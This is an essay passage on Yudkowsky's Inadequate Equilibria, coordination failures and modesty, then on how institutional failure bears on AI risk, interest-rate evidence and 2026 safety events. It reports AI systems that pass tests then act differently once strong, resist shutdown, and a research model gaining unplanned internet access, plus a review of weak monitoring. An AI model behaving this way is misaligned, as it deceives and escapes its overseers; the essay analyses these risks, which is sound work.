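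Cecie thinks pleas for public attention work the same way. So many people are shouting about so many outrages that a true warning about dying babies sounds like all the others. It also involves some biochemistry and has no obvious villain, so few people will pass it on. Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex, guesses that 10,000 families might be affected. If a tenth of them research the condition online and a tenth of those can tell the true warning from the false ones, only a hundred families are left to petition the FDA.

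The comparison with used cars is loose. A buyer may have no way to find a hidden fault before the sale, but anyone could have looked up the Boston figures. People don't because they would have to check hundreds of other claims as well.

### Equilibria that nobody can leave alone

Cecie's example of an inferior equilibrium is Craigslist, the classified-ads site. Suppose someone launches a better site called Danslist. Buyers stay on Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers stay because the buyers are. With invented payoffs (the buyers' first, then the sellers'), the situation looks like this:

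| | Sellers use Craigslist | Sellers use Danslist |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers use Craigslist | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Buyers use Danslist | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If one person leaves the site that everyone else uses, their payoff drops to 0, from 2 on Craigslist or 3 on Danslist. Everyone using Craigslist and everyone using Danslist are therefore both Nash equilibria, but Danslist is better for everyone.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a different problem:

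| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here you do better by defecting whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Even if the players agreed to cooperate, each would be tempted to cheat, and somebody would have to enforce the agreement. To move to Danslist, people only need enough confidence that others will move too, and once they have moved, no enforcement is needed. If buyers think the sellers will switch with probability p, they expect to gain by switching when 3p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p is above 40%. A Kickstarter-style pledge, which binds you only if enough other people sign up, can provide that confidence.

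Cecie sees scientific journals as a trap of this kind. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities do so because those journals carry the best work. An editor who demanded two replications of every finding would lose papers to rival journals. Publishers such as Elsevier can charge high prices for the same reason. In a few cases, an entire editorial board has resigned and started a new journal, and researchers in the field have followed.

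A start-up has to raise money in several rounds, so each venture capital investor has to consider what later investors will do. Suppose investors believe the best founders have red hair. An early investor who knows this is nonsense should still turn down a blonde founder if later investors will refuse to put in more money, because the company would then run out of cash. The later investors might not believe it either, but they have the same reason to refuse if they think the investors after them do.

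Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. A voter called Dennis prefers Carol to Bob and Bob to Alice, but expects Carol to come third. He votes for Bob to avoid wasting his vote, and so do other people who prefer Carol. Good candidates then avoid third parties, and two parties dominate. Cecie traces the rules that keep drugs like Omegaven out of American hospitals to voters and politicians stuck in this way.

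That last link is weak. Simplicio objects that many European countries have proportional representation and are still badly governed. Cecie answers that Europe did at least approve Omegaven, but Alexander puts the approval down to the usual random differences between countries' medical practices.

### Could the scheme be wrong?

Almost any failure can fit under one of the three headings. Yudkowsky admits that he sorted the causes somewhat arbitrarily, and that he included cognitive biases by "a clever sleight-of-hand". He argues that if you can see a decision-maker's bias but can't get them to believe you, you have information they can't learn from you, so the problem is asymmetric information. By that reasoning, any mistake an outsider can spot counts as asymmetric information, so we learn nothing from the fact that a mistake fits the scheme.

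Aaronson also questions how often such elaborate causes are needed. In his own struggles with bureaucracies, about two-thirds of the time he ended up facing one person who could have solved the problem with no downside for anyone and chose not to. The official may have seen a downside that Aaronson didn't, such as having to justify an exception to a superior. But if you can always assume a hidden downside, no example could count against the scheme.

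Cecie's theory does better when it predicts something. Simplicio asks what difference the theory makes, and Cecie points to gay marriage. Cecie suggests that politicians avoided supporting it because journalists would have reported their support as a blunder. If so, a slow change in public opinion should eventually produce a sudden change in what politicians dare to say. That is roughly what happened in the United States, though Cecie is explaining it after the event.

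Cecie tells the visitor that even a large, convincing study of Omegaven wouldn't fix things, because so much else is broken. The year after the book came out, the FDA approved the drug without such a study. It was enough for a small group of determined people to get the company to apply. The system was slow and probably caused many deaths, but it was easier to change than Cecie thought.

One of Yudkowsky's safeguards against seeing failure everywhere is to check rival explanations, including cynical ones. One such explanation, that babies were dying because their parents didn't care much about them, fails because some parents drove for hours every month to get fish oil from Boston when it was illegal to sell across state lines.

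Another is to remember that choosing between experts is far easier than outdoing them, just as it's easier to pick the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race than to win it. Yudkowsky thinks that, with a few exceptions, a person might substantially advance human knowledge in a field at most twice in a lifetime. About once a year, they might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them than the standard option, as he tried to do with the lights for winter depression. They can side with one group of experts against another, as he did over the Bank of Japan, much more often.

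He also recommends betting money on your beliefs. This is the most useful of his safeguards, because a lost bet is harder to explain away than a bad argument. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the masses it might have had. If every mass was equally likely to begin with, those results cut the odds in favour of the particle to a tenth of what they had been, so the bet made sense only if the original odds were below ten to one. Physicists found the particle in the remaining range. Yudkowsky concluded that he had underrated them and stopped making bets like that.

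### The dispute over modesty

To use any of this, you have to trust your own judgment of an institution, and advocates of modesty think you usually shouldn't. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for an especially strong version, in which your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other person who is equally good at judging the question.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments about whether a certain tree is an oak. Adam is 80% sure it is, and Beatrice 40%. A stranger who knew only this would split the difference at 60%, and over thousands of such trees this would work better than always siding with Adam or always siding with Beatrice. Adam has no more reason than the stranger to favour his own estimate, so he should say 60% too. Averaging more people's estimates improves accuracy further.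 If people's errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, the error in the average of n people is about σ/√n, so averaging ten people cuts the error to roughly a third.

Averaging people's estimates can go wrong when they know different things. Lewis shows this with an example from Hal Finney, the software developer whose deference to the majority Yudkowsky criticizes. Two coins have both landed heads. You see one and a friend sees the other, so each of you reports a 50% chance of two heads. After hearing each other's reports, you can both be certain that there are two heads, because anyone who had seen a tail would have reported 0%. But the average of your reports is still 50%.

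Lewis responds to inadequacy analysis by asking, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have bad incentives doesn't make you more reliable than they are. A drug company wants favourable results, for example, but these are easier to get for a drug that works, so even its biased research tends towards the truth. Lewis thinks even the best-known contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they are right more often than chance. He suggests that you can investigate an unorthodox idea while betting that the consensus is right.

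Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted on Japan, holds a similar view. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Sumner says that economists like him should argue for their own views, but that any of them who became dictator should adopt the consensus policy. He sees no objective reason to favour his own view over Paul Krugman's, so Yudkowsky had more confidence in Sumner's judgment than Sumner thinks anyone should have.

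Yudkowsky answers the case for modesty in the book's last three chapters, *Blind Empiricism*, *Against Modest Epistemology* and *Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence*. He objects to treating brains as interchangeable black boxes that produce opinions. He argues that you can often tell that some people reason better than others, and that the world would look very different if the average person reasoned as well as the best people he knows. He advises spending most of your time on the question itself, less on how reliable you and the experts are, and very little on whether you can trust your judgment of that reliability. He thinks much modesty comes from fear of failure, or from an urge to put down people who claim more status than they have.

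Lewis acknowledges that most of the philosophers and clever friends he would defer to reject his strong version of modesty, so by his own rule he should give it up. He suggests exempting beliefs about modesty itself, and admits that this is inelegant.

Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex praises the rest of the book but calls the part on modesty "basically a hit job". Yudkowsky says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people achieving great things, and Alexander replies that the purpose of modesty is to prevent mistakes. Alexander's father kept coming home from sales presentations convinced he should buy a time-share, and each time the family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it. Yudkowsky's advice may suit unusually good reasoners, but bad reasoners will also think it's meant for them. A 2017 review on the blog Bayesian Investor also objects to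 Yudkowsky's claim that looking at similar past cases often can't compete with a good theory. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters use both, and look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique.

Alexander and Lewis are right that Yudkowsky gives too little weight to the mistakes modesty prevents. But modesty doesn't tell you whom to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He concedes that choosing between such groups can come close to judging the question yourself. Gura's grant reviewers were sure the fats weren't to blame, while the people treating babies with fish oil thought they were. An outsider who wanted to defer to the experts would still have had to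 choose between them.

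## From failing institutions to pessimism about AI risk

*Inadequate Equilibria* mentions AI only in passing. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 many people worked on making AI more capable, but almost nobody worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He asks whether he should have inferred from academics' silence that there was no useful work to do. He shouldn't have, according to the book's account of research, because academics follow citations and grants, and alignment offered few of either.

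He also reports that in 2017 AI researchers often told him they didn't dare say aloud that they were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thinks Elon Musk got people talking about AGI in 2014 with an offhand remark about "summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking had written a careful essay on the subject without the same effect.

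MIRI tries to avoid such incentives. Donations from individuals fund it, so its researchers can spend years on a problem without publishing. When Yudkowsky explained this to people in Europe who study threats to humanity's survival, he meant only that MIRI's incentives differed from academia's, but they thought he was claiming that MIRI was better. Different incentives don't guarantee results, though. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he writes that MIRI had looked for a formal description of an agent that would accept being shut down, and hadn't found one that worked.

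### From organ donors to AGI

Before the book, MIRI had already used failing institutions to argue for caution about AI. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014) describes a meeting where influential people shared big ideas for improving the world. One of them proposed that countries copy each other's best practices, such as treating everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. The others found this boring because it was obviously right, but agreed it would never happen. The essay concludes that a civilization that fails in this way shouldn't be "playing with self-improving AGIs".

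It also gives a reason to expect a race. Hockey players left to themselves don't wear helmets, because playing without one gives a slight advantage. When nobody wears one, they all risk injury and no one gains an advantage, so nearly all of them would vote for a rule requiring helmets. Companies or countries competing to build AGI may drop safety precautions in the same way. But MIRI admitted that the question of civilizational competence was unsettled and would need at least a book-length argument.

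Yudkowsky argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that people won't start responding sensibly as AGI draws near. He starts with experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In a group, each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are alarmed. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AGI, because experts will always be able to dispute what a new result means.

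He adds a "law of continued failure". If a country is careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords, it won't become competent after thieves reveal a hundred million of the passwords, because a country able to react well to that disaster would have avoided it.

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017, the month the book came out, and MIRI published it in 2022. He wanted an AI project to have trustworthy leaders, secrecy about its discoveries, protection against spies, a commitment to the common good, a two-year lead over its rivals, and a technical chief who expected alignment to be extremely hard. He found no project that qualified. DeepMind was the obvious candidate in terms of resources, and OpenAI seemed to him further behind in several respects. "Adequate" here means good enough to give humanity a chance,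 which is looser than the book's definition.

He thought the last requirement was the hardest to meet, because people with ordinary caution can't recognise deeper caution. A new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares. This asymmetric information is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because a funder who can't recognise good safety thinking can't tell whether his is good.

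Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Leading institutions often fail at tasks much easier than controlling a machine cleverer than its makers. MIRI wrote this in 2014, and the book adds cases.
2. They fail because the decision-makers don't benefit from success, because those who know better can't prove it, or because nobody gains by changing course alone. This is the book's general account, and Yudkowsky doesn't apply it to AI there.
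3. All three causes affect AI. The company that builds AGI first collects the profit while everyone bears the risk, its board can't judge a safety plan, and slowing down alone only helps its rivals. MIRI described the race and Yudkowsky the trouble with judging safety, but sorting AI's problems under the three headings is a reconstruction.
4. Warnings won't fix this. This step is Yudkowsky's.
5. Alignment has to work on the first critical try, so institutions can't learn from a disaster and do better next time. This step is Yudkowsky's too, and MIRI's 2014 essay makes a similar point.
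6. Institutions will therefore probably mishandle AGI. Yudkowsky believes this, but deriving it from the first five steps is a reconstruction.

### The technical problem

Yudkowsky bases his pessimism mainly on technical difficulty rather than on failing institutions. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), someone asked whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons. He answered "Technical difficulties", and added that everybody would die even if the social situation were vastly better. But his explanation was largely about a coordination problem. He said that a few cooperating projects, or even several major governments unwilling to start a nuclear war, couldn't stop somebody else from building AGI up to two years later.

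*AGI Ruin* gives reasons that are more clearly technical. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, and a system can behave well for many reasons. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, because experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. An AI that knew what its makers wanted to see could pass their tests, then act differently once it was strong enough to defeat them. These problems could arise even in a world with excellent institutions, and he writes that many better-run worlds would die anyway.

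He returns to institutions at the end of the list. He thinks the field of AI safety attracts people who choose problems where they can publish a success, like the researchers in the book who seek citations, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He also thinks a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades ago.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods will kill everyone. They want governments to agree to stop its development. This would require institutions to cooperate on a scale that MIRI thought very unlikely in 2014, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't believe that institutional failure is certain.

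How bad things look depends heavily on the technical question, even for people who agree about institutions:

P(catastrophe) = P(hard) × P(failure if hard) + P(easy) × P(failure if easy)

Suppose two people think institutions have a 90% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. One is 90% sure that alignment is hard, so they put the chance of catastrophe at 83%. The other thinks there is a 30% chance that it is hard, and gets 41%.

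### Does failure carry over?

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, set out a case for hope in 2013, based on an outline by Carl Shulman. He argued that elites will probably act if they see signs that AI is coming, as they did about asteroids. Such signs are likely because performance in most areas of AI improves smoothly. He also argued that people have stronger selfish reasons to reduce AI risk than to cut carbon emissions, that elites can find good experts by simple means such as checking who has won Nobel prizes, and that early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

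Muehlhauser wasn't much comforted, because elites had plenty of warning about climate change and still handled it badly. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs above 10%, and expected any safety measures to fall short. His answer in *Elites and AI* to whether elites would cope was "probably not". AI has since improved in public for years, so the signs he was unsure about have appeared, and the dispute is now mostly about how well people respond.

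Organ donation is poor evidence of how politicians would handle AGI. Ignoring organ donation doesn't hurt a politician, whereas AGI could kill them. MIRI's essay mentions two encouraging cases. Humanity avoided all-out nuclear war, if only barely, and dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Yudkowsky chose the book's cases because they are failures, so they don't show how often institutions fail.

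The law of continued failure also fits the book's own cases badly. American hospitals cut their central-line infections, the FDA approved Omegaven, and the Bank of Japan changed course, all after failing badly for years. But these corrections were slow, and institutions might not have fourteen years to correct their failures with AGI.

AI developers also differ from central bankers in that a catastrophe would kill them too. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but a race can weaken it. Suppose two labs each value survival at 100 points and winning the race at another 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one lab races and 21% if both do. If its rival waits, a lab can expect 100 points from waiting and 0.8 × 110 = 88 from racing, so it waits. If its rival races, it can expect 80 points from waiting. Racing gives it an even chance of winning, and so an expected 0.79 × 105, or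 about 83 points, so it races. As with Craigslist and Danslist, each lab would make the better choice if it were confident that the other would too.

If the labs think the risks are 5% and 6%, racing against a rival who waits is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, which is better than waiting. Racing is also better if the rival races, so the labs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and somebody would have to enforce an agreement to wait. The fact that developers would suffer the catastrophe too therefore restrains them most when they think it is likely. Developers who think it is likely are also more likely to quit, leaving the work to people who are less worried.

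Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts much of the institutional argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that there may be no fire alarm and that the world could respond uselessly even if everyone accepted the risk. In 2019 he was "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID lowered his confidence. He adds that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

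But he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before the critical try, and that AI systems will help with alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks ordinary policy influence is much more likely to work than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive at all. He doubts that worlds where humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants. As evidence that Yudkowsky misjudges how science works, he cites the lost bet on the Higgs boson and Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group, rather than a large industry, would build real AI.

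One reader replied that many companies may have to solve alignment problems to sell their products, because nobody can use a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. This incentive is real, but it covers only the faults customers can see. A reader of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual improvement and then a jump to superintelligence, which would leave little time to apply lessons from earlier systems.

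The reader who brought up the power grid had privately written a list of objections, many of them the same as Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list was private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. If so, his critics, like the people he wanted to warn, were acting like the subjects in the smoke-filled room and waiting for someone else to react first.

### What interest rates can tell you

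Early in 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low interest rates were evidence against transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arriving soon. Their argument uses a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they won't be alive), g is economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and the 30% growth some expect from AI gives 31%. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die, so borrowers have to pay a higher rate to attract their money. An extra 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to ρ and to the interest rate.

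The American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Either investors were right that transformative AI was a long way off, or long-term bonds were badly overpriced and traders could have made at least $1 trillion on Treasury bonds alone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Yudkowsky could accept that the bonds were mispriced, because his strongest claim about markets covers only relative share prices over a few months.

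It is less clear that someone who expects extinction could profit. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $62 at a real rate of 1.6%. If the rate quickly rose to 3.6%, the price would fall to about $35, and someone who had sold the bond short would make about $27. But the short seller benefits only if the rate rises while there is still time to spend the money. If there is no fire alarm, other investors might never change their minds, or might do so only in the last few weeks.

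Borrowing works better, because you keep whatever you haven't repaid when the world ends. But even at the government's rate, a 30-year loan of $100,000 would cost about $4,200 a year in today's money, so you would have repaid $42,000 if the world ended after ten years. Banks charge private borrowers more and usually want security for a loan that size. You could make some profit this way, but probably not enough for a few pessimists to move the price of government bonds. You might also prefer to keep saving, since your savings will matter only if you are wrong. The market could therefore be wrong about extinction and still be nearly inexploitable for people who know it is wrong. Low rates are good evidence of what most investors believe, but weaker evidence that they are right.

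Later work has complicated the theory. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for wealth because the rich will control more of the AI labour, and finds that this competition also raises interest rates before transformative AI arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing.

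Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term bond yields, instead of rising as expected, typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have come to expect less growth or less danger. But AI could also make them more uncertain, and uncertain people save more, which lowers rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether the fall means pessimism about growth. Because AI could push yields up or down, it's hard to infer a date for transformative AI from them.

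### The record in 2026

Events in 2026 give more direct evidence about institutions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This response is some evidence against the law of continued failure, because OpenAI stopped work and changed its rules after a limited incident. However, it had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, so the first warning hadn't been enough. The September pause also lasted only eleven days and didn't bind OpenAI's rivals.

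METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. In its October review, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review reduces asymmetric information, and this one showed that readers of the public report were missing important evidence. If METR is right, the risk may not stay low as the models improve.

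The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, comes closest of these to a coordinated move. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. If all six do so, none will be at a disadvantage to the others for going first. But auditors hired by the companies have an incentive to keep their clients happy, and minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027.
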